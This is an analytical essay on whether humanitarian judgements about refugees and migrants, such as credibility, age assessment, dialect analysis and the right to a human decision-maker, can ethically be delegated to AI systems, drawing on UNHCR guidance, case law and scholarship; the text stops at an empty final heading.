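# The ethics of delegating humanitarian judgements about migration and displacement to AI systems

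## Which decisions about displaced people are at issue, and what AI does in them

Governments and aid agencies decide who is a refugee, where displaced people will live, who receives aid and who may stay in a country on compassionate grounds. These are all humanitarian judgements because they depend on need, danger or compassion. Officials have long based them on interviews, documents and reports on foreign countries. AI systems now do part of this work. Some summarise testimony or search the country reports, while others estimate a claimant's age or place of origin. The ethical questions are how far a decision may rely on a system's output and whether it requires an understanding of the person that automated analysis lacks.

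### One claim, from arrival to decision

When a girl lands in Britain without papers, gives her age as sixteen and asks for asylum, immigration officers first decide whether to treat her as a child. Under the present rule, described in *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026), they must do so unless two officers independently conclude that her looks and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that she is "significantly over 18". This decision, made before anyone asks her why she fled, determines what housing she gets, whether she risks detention with adults, and whether a responsible adult sits with her at her interview. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, is testing software that estimates age from a photograph, and may use it in these decisions from 2027.

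She then lodges her claim. If she had applied in Germany, the asylum office could have asked her to describe a picture over the telephone, and a program would have estimated which dialect she was speaking. Her interview comes next, and the transcript can run to fifty pages or more. In Britain, a large language model (an AI system that has learned from text and generates text) summarises the transcript for the caseworker. A second tool finds and summarises country information, which is evidence about conditions in the country she has left. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both tools as aids that cannot replace any part of the decision. The caseworker decides how much of the girl's account to accept, compares it with the country information, and grants or refuses protection.

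### What the caseworker has to decide

Refugee status determination is the procedure by which a state or UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, decides whether someone is a refugee. The test comes from the 1951 Refugee Convention, which was limited to events before 1951 until a 1967 protocol removed that limit. A refugee is a person outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and who cannot, or because of that fear will not, seek that country's protection. Someone fleeing famine or natural disaster does not meet the test unless they also have such a fear.

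Under UNHCR's *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* (2019), the examiner first establishes the facts and then applies the refugee definition to them. Most of the software in the girl's case concerns the facts. The country-information tool also affects the second step, because the notes it summarises supply the policy basis for decisions.

Lawyers disagree about what "well-founded fear" requires. UNHCR says it has two elements, a state of mind and an objective situation that supports it. The examiner must therefore assess the claimant's personality, because people with different convictions react differently to the same threat. *The Michigan Guidelines on Well-Founded Fear*, a statement of principles on the same phrase, reject the "subjective element" as unnecessary and warn that it can lead examiners to undervalue good evidence of actual risk. If fear is part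 of the test, delegating the decision to an AI system means delegating a judgement about the claimant's state of mind, whereas the question looks more like a forecast if only risk counts. The *Guidelines* still call for due regard for every risk particular to the applicant.

People who flee seldom carry proof of what happened to them, so the case often rests on credibility assessment, which is deciding which parts of a claimant's account to accept as true. UNHCR's rules for this are more lenient than those of an ordinary court. The claimant bears the burden of proof in principle, but the examiner shares the duty of finding the facts. A false statement is not by itself a reason to refuse a claim. Claimants who learned to fear officials at home may not speak freely to officials abroad, so the examiner has to gain their trust before expecting a full account. When proof is lacking, the examiner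 should give the claimant the benefit of the doubt, provided that the examiner has checked all the available evidence and finds the claimant generally credible, and that the account is coherent, plausible and consistent with generally known facts.

The standard of proof is low too. Claimants need only establish "to a reasonable degree", in UNHCR's words, that life in their country of origin has become intolerable for one of the listed reasons, or would be so on return. If a tribunal treats a one-in-ten chance of torture as sufficient, ten claimants who each face that chance all qualify, even though on average nine of them would not be tortured if they returned. Maya Ellen Hertz, William Hamilton Byrne and Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen argue in Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025) that present AI models can pick out small risks across a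 large body of cases, as in a financial portfolio, but are much worse at judging whether one individual's low probability of harm meets the standard.

A claimant is a refugee as soon as she meets the refugee definition, and recognition, according to UNHCR, only declares this status. A state that refuses her has therefore made a mistake about her status, even if nobody notices. It may also break the rule of non-refoulement, which forbids returning people to places where they face persecution or serious harm. That rule binds border officers before any decision on status, and under UNHCR's basic procedural requirements, they should refer possible refugee cases to a higher authority.

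Governments have more discretion over compassionate permission to stay than over refugee status. The conference that adopted the Convention expressed only a "hope" that states would extend similar treatment, as far as possible, to people outside its definition of a refugee. A man with a grave illness, or a family with deep roots in a town, may have a strong moral case but no claim to refugee status. Other treaties protect some of these people, including those who would face torture on return, but beyond those duties a government can choose whom it lets stay. An official who refuses refugee status to someone who meets the definition makes a legal error, but two officials can reach opposite decisions on the same compassionate request without either misapplying a legal test.

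When a whole population flees at once, states have sometimes skipped individual examination and treated every member of the group as a refugee unless there was evidence to the contrary. UNHCR's explanation is that the need is urgent and interviewing everyone is impossible. This practice complicates any claim that granting refuge always requires someone to understand a life story, though here the shortcut favours the claimant.

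### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system's output do part of the work of a decision, and it comes in four degrees.

A system informs when it adds evidence that the official weighs with the rest, as a dialect report does. It filters when it determines which material or cases reach the official, and in what form or order, as a summary does when it replaces a transcript. It recommends when it proposes an outcome that a person can accept or reject, as in a Swiss trial of an algorithm that suggested where to place asylum seekers. It decides when its output takes effect without anyone reviewing it, as a formula would if it put households on a list for cash aid and no caseworker looked at the list.

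The same tool can move from one degree to another depending on how people use it. *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026), stated that British caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. The interview summary then serves as information, but if a caseworker relies on it instead, it filters the evidence. EIN, a British immigration-law service, reported a stricter legal opinion that both British tools "funnel, filter" what the decision-maker sees by design, because they write new text instead of indexing the sources. The table follows that opinion.

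The account of the search tool's status relies on *Automating the hostile environment*, a report by the British campaign group Open Rights Group (ORG). The evidence on case triage is weaker. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* relays a Guardian article about another ORG report, which names the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases system. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions.

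| Use | User | Degree of delegation | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview summaries | UK Home Office | Filtering | Operational since April (Norris) |
| Country-information search | UK Home Office | Filtering | Available to all asylum decision-makers (Open Rights Group) |
| Dialect recognition | German asylum office | Informing | In use since 2017 |
| Case triage | UK Home Office | Filtering | In use, on second-hand reports (UA.News) |
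| Facial age estimation | UK Home Office | Informing | Under test, planned for 2027 |

None of these systems grants or refuses a claim. Outside the asylum procedure, software can also recommend a place to live, rank households by estimated need, or forecast how many people a conflict will displace. The forecasts inform plans for whole populations rather than decisions on individual claims.

### Dialect recognition and age estimation

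Germany's dialect program shows how much a tool can affect decisions even when it officially only informs them. Juliane Beck describes the procedure in Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026). The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees uses the program on applicants over fourteen whose identity papers are missing or suspect. A staff member dials an internal number, and the applicant describes a picture in their mother tongue for two or three minutes. The software compares the recording with statistical models of five Arabic dialects, Dari and Farsi, then returns probabilities, for example 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. If the result conflicts with the applicant's stated origin, the interviewer can use it to ask more pointed questions.

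Those percentages measure how closely a voice resembles a model, not the probability that the speaker comes from a particular state. Dialects cross borders, and people who have spent years travelling pick up other ways of speaking, so the program is least reliable for the applicants whose origin is hardest to establish. German officials have described its value as evidence in two ways. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research quotes the federal government as saying that the results "can neither confirm nor refute" what an applicant says about her origin. But the asylum office's instruction to staff, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, says that speech analysis can help verify or disprove the country of origin. A caseworker who follows the instruction will give the report more weight than the government's statement allows.

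The asylum office puts the recognition rate of its dialect software at up to 85%. Collado Lopez, drawing on a 2025 survey of AI in EU asylum systems, gives failure rates of 15 to 20% for Arabic and 27% for Persian dialects, and counts 7,808 analyses in the first half of 2022. At the lowest of those failure rates, about 1,170 of the resulting reports would have pointed to the wrong dialect. It is unknown how many of these changed a decision, and the office cannot say precisely how its staff weigh the reports. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the program in 2024, but the results were still unpublished as of June 2026. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, Mark Liberman, who directs the consortium that supplies most of the training data, said he was sceptical about machine classification of spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto, though he added that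 he was no expert on those languages. The office dropped Pashto in April 2023. Beck reports that no other country actively uses such software, though several use some kind of language analysis. The Dutch immigration service, IND, acknowledges in a flyer that the field has not yet agreed on common scientific standards.

Age estimation raises the same difficulty with a sharper cut-off. According to the Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), even the best systems have an error margin of around 2.5 years near the boundary between sixteen and eighteen. An error of that size could lead the system to classify the girl in the example as an adult. The ministry responds by leaving a margin, much as shops challenge anyone who looks under 25 before selling alcohol, and by keeping the decision with the officer. A wide margin would protect most children but place more adults among them. Jha recounts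 that Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed a leaked internal evaluation and found that the system classified more than two-thirds of sixteen-year-olds as adults when the images were of the lower quality usual at borders.

### Two kinds of error

A wrongful refusal denies protection to a refugee, while a wrongful grant recognises someone who is not one. A wrongful grant uses up places and money and may weaken public support for asylum, but the authorities can still reach the person and reopen the case if they learn of a fraud. A wrongful refusal can lead to prison, torture or death, and after removal it is often too late to correct the error.

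Refusals are also hard to check. An appeal can catch some wrong refusals before the claimant has to leave, if she has a lawyer and enough time. Once she has left, the refusing state does not usually track what happens to her, and people who come to harm are poorly placed to report it. Even a safe return would not show that the refusal was right, because under a low standard of proof a woman who faced a one-in-ten risk of harm was a refugee even if the harm never happened. Hertz and colleagues conclude that there is no "ground truth", meaning no reliable record of right answers against which to measure a system, and add that human decision-makers differ too much to supply one.

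British age decisions offer a rare chance to see errors against the claimant, because local authorities sometimes reassess people the Home Office has treated as adults. Inspectors sampled 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. In 29 of them, the Home Office had treated someone as an adult and a local authority later reached its own conclusion; 22 of those 29 people turned out to be children. This is not the error rate for everyone treated as an adult, since the cases that went to a local authority may well have been the doubtful ones. But officers made these serious mistakes without any software, and the mistakes came to light only because a local authority reassessed the cases.

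There are five broad positions on what AI should do in these decisions. The first is that a claim for refuge is an account of a life which only another person can understand, so no system is fit to judge it. The second is that a state owes people a human decision-maker even where a machine would make fewer mistakes. The third, which opposes both, is that whoever decides most accurately, person or machine, should decide, because errors send people back to danger. Many governments favour a fourth position, a compromise in which AI may assist as long as a person makes the decision. The fifth, held by critics of border technology, is that AI strengthens exclusion whoever decides. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) raises a similar concern, warning that tools introduced as advisory often become authoritative.

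## The view that a claim for refuge needs a person to understand it

Some refugee lawyers doubt that an AI system can judge an asylum claim. An examiner has to work out what a claimant fears and why, and whether a broken or contradictory account may still be true, and these lawyers think only another person can do that. The argument concerns knowledge, so it would fail if machines came to understand claimants as well as people do. The separate argument that a state owes people a human decision-maker could still hold.

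### Three meanings of "subjective"

People on both sides of the debate call asylum decisions subjective, and they mean at least three things by it. They may mean the claimant's own fear, which she has whether or not anyone detects it. They may mean the examiner's understanding of her, which depends on the examiner's life experience and their exchange in the interview. Or they may mean arbitrary variation, as when two examiners reach opposite results on the same file because one is tired or suspicious.

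Arbitrary variation in examiners' decisions is a defect that a consistent machine could reduce. The claimant's fear, however, is at least evidence and, on UNHCR's reading, part of the legal test, so a procedure that ignored it would not be deciding whether the claimant is a refugee. A minister who promises that software will make asylum decisions "less subjective" probably means that it will reduce arbitrary variation, but the software may also ignore the fear. Critics of automation who defend human subjectivity in general make the opposite mistake, because they defend suspicious examiners as well as perceptive ones. *Intelligent Borders* (Amoroso, 2024), an article on AI and refugee law, uses "subjective" in both senses without contradiction. It treats the claimant's subjective fear as central to refugee status, and it warns that interviews rely on the examiner's "subjective assessment",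 which is open to unconscious bias.

### What UNHCR asks of an examiner

The best legal support for this view is UNHCR's *Handbook*. The agency reasons that because fear is subjective, the examiner's main task is to evaluate the applicant's statements, and judging conditions in her country comes second. The examiner should consider her family background, the groups she belongs to and how she interprets her own situation. Even an exaggerated fear may be well-founded if the circumstances justify it, so an examiner who concludes that the danger is smaller than the claimant thinks still has to decide whether her fear is justified.

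UNHCR also expects claimants to explain their cases poorly. Refugees rarely use the phrase "fear of persecution", and people who have suffered for their opinions may be unable to describe what happened in political terms. Claimants do not have to work out why they were targeted, because that is the examiner's responsibility. A woman might talk about officials who kept closing her brother's market stall and never mention that her family belongs to a minority. The examiner would have to recognise that the closures might be persecution and ask her more about them.

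The agency's advice on method follows from this. A questionnaire will not normally give the examiner enough information to decide, so at least one personal interview is necessary. The examiner may need another interview to resolve contradictions, and should look for an explanation of anything the claimant misstated or hid. Single incidents can mislead an examiner who takes them out of context, since a minor one may have been "the last straw" after years of harassment. Examiners must apply the criteria "in a spirit of justice and understanding", and must not let a feeling that someone is an "undeserving case" influence them. The *Handbook* concludes that the work is not "a mechanical and routine process" and that it requires training, specialised knowledge and, more importantly, an understanding of the applicant's situation and "the human factors involved".

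These passages carry less weight against AI than they may seem to. UNHCR first issued the *Handbook* in 1979, so it presumably had in mind officials who follow a routine, and the text is guidance that does not bind states. The *Handbook* also allows examiners to recognise some refugees whose fear they cannot assess. When an applicant is mentally ill, it tells the examiner to rely more on the objective situation and less on what the applicant says. It assumes that children under sixteen are normally too immature to have a well-founded fear in the adult sense, but they can still be refugees. The examiner may look instead at whether the child arrived with a group of refugees, or whether the parents wanted the child abroad because of persecution. Even in these cases, UNHCR still wants someone to understand the applicant. It says that inquiries about mentally ill applicants should be more searching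 than usual, and that children's cases generally need experts in how children think.

### Two dates for one arrest

*The Human in the Feedback Loop* (Kinchin, 2024) makes the most detailed argument that AI systems reason in the wrong way. Niamh Kinchin, a legal scholar at the University of Wollongong in Australia, focuses on predictive analytics, which forecasts the outcomes of cases. Developers usually give such a system old cases labelled with their results. The system finds which features went with grants or refusals and applies that pattern to new cases. Kinchin classes this as induction, which moves from particular cases to a general rule. She argues that refugee examiners use abduction, or inference to the best explanation. They start with an observation, think of hypotheses that would explain it, and choose the best one given what they know about the world.

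Suppose an Iranian woman tells officials that the police arrested her after a protest. The record of her first interview puts the arrest in February 2020, and the record of her second puts it in February 2021. She may have invented the arrest and forgotten which date she gave. The police may have arrested her twice. Distress may have blurred her memory, as research on trauma suggests it can in truthful people. Or the interpreter may have converted the date wrongly. The Iranian year starts in March, so an interpreter has to add 621 to the year for most dates, but 622 for dates between January and the Iranian new year. The month of Bahman 1399 fell in January and February 2021. If the woman said "Bahman 1399" in both interviews, her account was consistent, and the first record could be wrong because the interpreter added 621.

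A predictive system would handle the discrepancy differently. Katsikouli's study of Danish asylum appeals, one of several that Kinchin examines, recorded each applicant's nationality, gender, religion and other features, including whether the case contained discrepancies. This woman's file would have a "yes" under that heading. If past applicants with discrepancies lost more often, the "yes" would lower her predicted chance of success by the same amount whether she had lied, misremembered or been the victim of someone else's arithmetic error. Developers could add a heading for calendar errors, but only after someone had thought of the problem and checked the old files for it. The Danish researchers were studying how appeals turn out, and Kinchin does not accuse them of trying to replace judges. She worries that governments will use such models to guide future decisions.

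Kinchin builds on the refugee law scholar Hilary Evans Cameron, who argues that examiners should test their favoured explanation against five considerations from John Josephson's work on abductive reasoning. In the case of the two dates, these considerations would work as follows.

1. How decisively does the explanation beat its rivals? If recordings of both interviews contain the same Iranian date, the interpreter's mistake wins easily.
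2. How good is the explanation by itself? The mistake should produce exactly the gap of one year that appears in the records, and it does.
3. How thoroughly did the examiner look for other explanations? An examiner who thought only of lying and forgetting never reached the calendar.
4. How pressing is the need to decide now? One more question to the woman would take a few minutes.
5. What would a mistake cost? A wrongful refusal could send her back to prison.

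Evans Cameron concludes that the claimant's explanation should stand unless another is decisively stronger. She also points out that examiners often have their own theory, typically that the claimant is an economic migrant who is lying. In a normal trial, the other side would have to state and defend its theory. An asylum interview has no other side, so the examiner's theory may go untested.

### Where Kinchin's argument is weak and where it is strong

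Part of the argument depends on using "induction" in two senses. In the legal reasoning that Evans Cameron criticises, a court must establish each fact before it can build on it. England's Court of Appeal rejected that approach for asylum claims in *Karanakaran* (2000), and held that examiners should keep doubtful facts in consideration and weigh everything together at the end. For example, a claimant might describe three threats, each 40% likely to have happened and each enough to show that she is in danger. A court that threw out every event less likely than not would have nothing left to weigh. Yet if the three events are independent, the probability that at least one happened is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

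Predictive models need not discard evidence in the same way, although Kinchin suggests that they do. Machine learning is inductive in that it generalises from examples, and a model that outputs a probability can add up many weak pieces of evidence without discarding any. In this respect, a statistical model may do better than a court that reasons in a chain.

Her objections to the training data are more convincing. A past grant shows that an examiner found both fear and danger, so a system that learns from grants cannot tell the two apart, and past claimants' fear affects a new claimant's case. Such data also give past persecution more weight than the law does, because a claimant may have a well-founded fear of something that has never happened to her. And the data contain few examples of unusual claims, such as one from a family with powerful enemies in an otherwise peaceful region.

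The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a Council of Europe body that Kinchin cites, also noted in 2018 that software used to try to predict judgments of the European Court of Human Rights had matched groups of words with decisions the court had already formalised. It had not worked from an applicant's raw account. A program can score well on such a test because judges and clerks have already turned a confused story into an orderly statement of facts, which is work that Kinchin says a machine cannot do.

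She allows that prediction may be useful, and sees promise in a design by McGregor Richmond that would map how the pieces of evidence in a case relate to one another, as long as a person makes the final decision.

### Reading fear in a face

Amoroso bases his argument on the interview. He writes that an examiner cannot fully understand why someone fled without "looking into the eyes of the applicant". When the facts are uncertain or the account is inconsistent, the examiner may be able to infer from a claimant's fearful behaviour that the danger at home is real. Citing the Canadian Supreme Court's decision in *Ward* (1993), Amoroso adds that the law presumes a likelihood of persecution once the examiner has established that the claimant is afraid. He argues that AI systems cannot reason from presumptions.

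The last claim is doubtful. A presumption is a rule about what to conclude when some of the evidence is missing, and programmers have written rules of that form for decades. Establishing the fear that triggers the presumption is much harder, and people are not obviously good at this either. Amoroso himself cites an Australian ruling that examiners should treat demeanour with great caution. In an August 2025 essay, Roshan Melwani, who interviewed refugees at a human rights law firm, describes a Somali client he calls AB. AB told him how militiamen had smashed a stone into his face and how his captors had made him drink their urine, and he smiled between sentences, as if to reassure his listener. An examiner looking for visible terror might have disbelieved him.

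Treating fear as something to detect also gives governments a reason to buy devices that claim to detect inner states, especially when asylum systems require more proof of them. Kinchin fears that authorities will turn to lie detectors and emotion recognition because predictive systems cannot measure subjective fear. Between 2016 and 2019, a European project called iBorderCtrl developed a system in which an on-screen avatar questioned travellers while software searched their faces for tiny movements that supposedly reveal lying. Reporters from The Intercept, an American news site, tried it in 2019 and wrote that they triggered a false positive straight away.

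### Whether fear belongs in the test

In *Is there a Subjective Element in the Refugee Convention's Requirement*, Hathaway and Hicks (2005) argue that the law does not require the claimant to feel afraid. If they are right, much of Amoroso's argument loses its basis. The English word "fear" can mean trepidation, but it can also mean an expectation, as in "I fear you are mistaken". The French text of the Refugee Convention, which has equal authority, uses a verb with the same two meanings. Hathaway and Hicks read the word as expectation. On their reading, a person expresses that expectation by asking for protection, and the state then has to find out whether the facts support it.

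They give several reasons. The treaty ends a person's refugee status when the circumstances that made her a refugee cease to exist, with no mention of whether she is still afraid. Examiners also have no principled way to assess fear, so they rely on artificial signs of it and turn away people in real danger, some of whom are in fact afraid. The gentler practice of letting visible fear strengthen a weak case, which is close to what Amoroso recommends, is also unfair, because it favours people who show their emotions, regardless of the risk they face. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal made a similar point in *Yusuf* (1991), observing that the refugee definition was not meant to exclude "brave or simply stupid persons" in favour of the timid.

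Hathaway and Hicks acknowledge that theirs is a minority view. The highest courts of Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have all said the test has a subjective and an objective element. But their view has influential supporters. The colloquium that discussed their analysis in 2004 also produced *The Michigan Guidelines on Well-Founded Fear*, and Kinchin herself co-wrote a proposal in 2022 to take subjective fear out of the test.

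Hathaway and Hicks argue that refugee status should not depend on the claimant's fear, but even if they are right, the examiner still has to understand the claimant. They insist that examiners inquire into the risk to each individual, treat her testimony as evidence, and consider whether her physical or psychological condition would make the expected harm worse for her than for others. A week in a police cell, for example, may be devastating for a man whom the same police have tortured before, even if another man could bear it. The examiner must still judge whether the claimant is telling the truth and what return would do to her, so the dispute over AI shifts from reading emotions to assessing credibility and harm.

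### What language models change

Kinchin's argument is mostly about systems that sort cases into categories. She adds in one sentence that generative AI makes no difference to it, because generative AI too finds correlations and does not reason as lawyers do. That answer is no longer sufficient. A current language model given both transcripts of the Iranian woman's interviews can suggest that she lied, that there were two arrests, that her memory failed or that someone converted the date wrongly. It can also do the conversion and draft a question for her. Whatever happens inside the model, it has produced rival hypotheses and compared them using background knowledge, which are the steps Kinchin lists for abduction.

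Some of the older examples are also outdated. To show why legal reasoning is hard to reduce to formal rules, Kinchin borrows James Franklin's 2012 point that the meaning of "tall" depends on whether the speaker is describing a man, a woman or a child. Language models handle that sort of context easily. The label "abduction" does not settle much either. Amoroso says that AI systems already reason abductively, by which he means that they draw uncertain conclusions from partly uncertain premises. He counts this against them, but human examiners reason in the same way.

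The argument therefore has to identify something that a fluent list of explanations lacks. One possibility is a sense of how much certainty the law requires. Suppose the model judges it 55% likely that the woman invented her arrest. If it had to name the most plausible explanation, it would answer that she lied. But a 45% chance that the police did arrest her may still mean a serious risk if she returns, and the standard of proof in asylum is low. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, warn more generally that a system bypasses a basic protection if it decides on weak evidence without applying the legal rules on who should win when the evidence is insufficient. This is a serious danger in a badly designed tool, but it does not prove that a machine cannot do the task, since the designers could instruct it to give claimants the benefit of the doubt and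 then check whether it does.

Linna and Linna also observe that training a model on legal texts does not help it determine whether someone was in a particular place at a particular time. Their paper describes problems and does not test any models. A judge could not determine this from law books alone either, but a judge can question the witness.

Kinchin has since restated her position in terms of understanding. Tse (2025), in *The ‘life-changing’ risks of AI replacing human reasoning*, quotes her as saying that a machine cannot understand the difference between genuine fear and reasonable fear. Taken literally, this is hard to defend, because a language model can explain the difference and apply it to textbook cases. It is more persuasive as a claim about evidence, because most of these systems receive only a transcript, which is not enough to establish whether a particular claimant is afraid,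 and of what.

There is a little experimental evidence on how well models analyse accounts of trauma. Melwani describes a 2024 pilot study in which So and colleagues adapted a GPT model to analyse psychiatric interviews with North Korean defectors. The model was fairly accurate at labelling symptoms of trauma, scoring 0.82 out of 1, but poor at matching the symptoms to the sections of the transcript where they appeared. The study is a reason to test current tools on refugees' interviews, but it cannot show how well they would do, because the model is now old and diagnosing symptoms differs from assessing asylum claims.

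### Questions, silences and a shared life

The clearest limit of a system working from a file is that it cannot question the claimant. Britain's summarising tool starts with a finished transcript. If the interviewer never asked the Iranian woman which calendar she was using, no summary can supply her answer. The same objection applies to human officials who judge people from documents. In principle, a language model could conduct the interview itself and ask follow-up questions.

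It is unclear whether claimants would confide in a machine. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people told it about their private lives. Some refugees might likewise find it easier to describe a rape to a machine than to a stranger in uniform. But unlike ELIZA's users, they would be talking to a machine that belongs to the interior ministry and officially records what they say, so claimants who are afraid to speak freely to officials may be just as wary of it.

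Noticing what a claimant leaves out is harder than asking questions, and it often takes time. AB told Melwani about the windowless room where his captors had held him only after several conversations. Melwani argues that hesitations, tears and half-finished memories help to show that an account is true, and that an AI system looking for a clear narrative hardly registers them. Software can mark the pauses in a recording, and a language model can point out that an account of three days in custody omits the second night. A summary is less likely to preserve such a gap, because it is meant to report what the claimant did say. Wording also matters. Melwani notes that "left" conveys less urgency than "fled", and "stayed" less fear than "hid". He offers these as illustrations and does not count how often the British tool makes such changes.

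Interpreting a silence requires knowing why people keep quiet. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people learn some things only by having a human body and growing up among other people, and that they cannot put all of it into words. He disagreed with John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum wrote that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make computers wise. He also thought that handing such tasks to a computer would be wrong even if it performed them well, a moral objection that does not depend on whether a computer has the relevant knowledge.

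Applied to asylum, his argument is that an examiner knows shame from having felt it, and so may guess why a father leaves his daughter out of his story. The militiamen who held AB called him "langaap", which Melwani translates roughly as "minority" and which AB experienced as being told he was nothing. A language model may well be able to define the word, and might explain it better than a British caseworker who has never met a Somali. But the model would draw on what people have written about the insult, whereas the caseworker could compare it with humiliations of her own.

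This experience is useful only to the extent that it applies to the claimant's situation. A caseworker who grew up in a safe country has absorbed ideas about how frightened people behave, and some of them are wrong. Kinchin cites McNamara and Tikka, who warn that officials' assumptions about how people would act can lead them to discount the reality of persecution. An examiner may find it implausible that a woman went back to her house for a photograph while soldiers were in the street, because the examiner would have run. The examiner can correct this by asking her why she did it and listening to the answer, but only in the interview. An official who decides from the transcript alone lacks most of the advantages that this view attributes to people.

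## The view that people are owed a human decision-maker

Some lawyers and philosophers believe that a state owes a human decision-maker to anyone it may send back to danger, much as it owes a defendant a trial even when the police have caught the right man. Suppose officials wrongly refuse ten in every hundred refugees who apply, and a machine would wrongly refuse only five. These lawyers and philosophers would still want a person to decide, whereas anyone who opposes AI because it misunderstands claimants would have to reconsider.

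European data-protection law gives people a qualified right to avoid fully automated decisions, but a legal right can exist without a good justification. Shany (2023), who studies how campaigners and lawmakers have justified new human rights, looks for a moral claim, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The moral claim here draws on four ideas: that claimants should be heard, that a judge should be able to change places with the person judged, that some decisions call for compassion, and that someone should be responsible for a refusal. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines the main arguments for such a right and concludes that none justifies it in general.

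### Being heard

A man who tells an official why he fled is giving reasons and asking someone to accept them. On this view, deciding his future without anyone considering those reasons is disrespectful, even if the decision is correct. Melwani opens his essay with the complaint that a machine "cannot hear my story". An AI system can hear it in the sense that it can take in every word and change its output accordingly, but it does not come to care what happens to the man, as this argument requires of a listener.

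Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that the law values personal participation so highly. Most defendants in American criminal trials speak through lawyers, and those who represent themselves must follow strict formal rules. He also questions whether people keep more of their dignity in front of a human official. An official who processes cases in bulk may judge a person in minutes, discuss their failings aloud, or simply dislike them, and an impersonal machine would spare people this treatment.

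The comparison with lawyers doesn't settle whether people are owed a human decision-maker, because a defendant whose lawyer speaks for them is still heard by a human judge. The point about dignity is more serious, because some asylum interviewers are hostile. But a right to a human interviewer could allow for this by letting people waive it. A claimant who dreads describing an assault to a stranger could choose the machine, while others kept their human interviewer. The choice would be real only if those who asked for a person did not have to wait a year longer.

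Huq admits that he may not have a complete answer to the legal philosopher T.R.S. Allan, who argues that the law's moral claim to citizens' allegiance depends on citizens taking part as responsible equals. Asylum seekers are not citizens, and a state that is about to remove them can hardly appeal to their allegiance. But they also have no vote, and their asylum claim may be their only chance to address the government that holds power over them, so a hearing matters more to them than to most citizens.

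Officials already decide many cases on paper, which is a harder problem for this argument. In *Baker* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court held that an immigration officer could decide a mother's request to stay on humanitarian grounds without an oral hearing, provided she could make her case fully in writing. If respect required a meeting, much of the present human system would fail to show it too. Defenders can reply that a letter can move its reader, but this requires the official to read the claimant's own words. On this view, an official who reads only an AI summary has not heard the claimant, even though a person signs the decision.

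In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) takes the criticism further, concluding that the right has failed in all its aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He argues that the law should foster human agency by other means as well as by keeping "humans in the loop". In an asylum case, this might mean letting the claimant read and correct the summary of her interview before anyone relies on it. That would help her more than having an official sign the decision after reading only the summary.

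### What people say they want

Huq suspects that the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which today's children may not share when they grow up. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise suggests that the public may one day call for AI to make government decisions. For now, people seem to prefer human decision-makers. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research on a "human-AI fairness gap", the tendency to see human judges as fairer than AI judges. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found such a gap in two experiments reported in 2022. It narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and when they could understand its decision, which suggests that people want a human judge partly because they want a fair procedure.

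Huq cites other evidence of the preference, some of it weaker than it looks. In a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture, a majority of patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but virtual care may still come from a human doctor. The case of Flint, Michigan, is stronger evidence, because it shows that people will sometimes give up accuracy for a process they prefer, even when their own drinking water is at stake. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer of them.

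None of this evidence comes from asylum seekers or refugees, whose answers could differ in either direction. Answers would also depend heavily on a survey's wording. If people are asked whether they would like "a human" or "a machine" to decide, most may picture the human as a patient listener, when the real alternative is a caseworker with forty minutes and a target to meet. A more useful survey would describe the interview, the waiting time and the rate of wrongful refusals under each arrangement. It would also include people who had already been interviewed, including some who had been refused.

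### Changing places

When jurors convict a neighbour of theft, they know that another jury could one day try them under the same law. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that this possibility makes judgement a form of self-rule. A judge who could also be tried has reason to think "there but for the grace of god" before passing sentence. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In later work they call the possibility of reversed roles a reason to keep some judgements human even if machines became better by every measure of usefulness.

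This argument fits asylum badly. A British caseworker will never seek asylum in Britain. She applies a law that binds claimants but not her, and that claimants had no part in making. If judgement must be a form of self-rule, asylum decisions do not meet that standard, whether a person or a machine makes them.

A weaker but more defensible version of the argument is that a caseworker could become a refugee herself, as many comfortable Europeans did in the 1930s and 1940s, and so can imagine needing a stranger to believe her, while an AI system could never be in that position. But the risk to her is remote, and many officials may never think about it. The argument would also support hiring former refugees as examiners more than keeping the present workforce.

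Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that human judges must be able to change places with the people they judge, but denies that AI judges must. He treats role reversal as a means to further ends, which a society with AI judges might secure in another way. For example, one worry about judges who are above the law is that they may protect their own class, but a machine has no class to protect.

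The people who commission the system do have interests, though. A minister who wants fewer claims granted can have it adjusted, and will never be judged by it. Whatever protection role reversal offers would therefore have to apply to ministers and designers as well as to caseworkers. Courts and public audits might restrain them, but would not make them subject to the system's decisions.

### Compassion as a legal test

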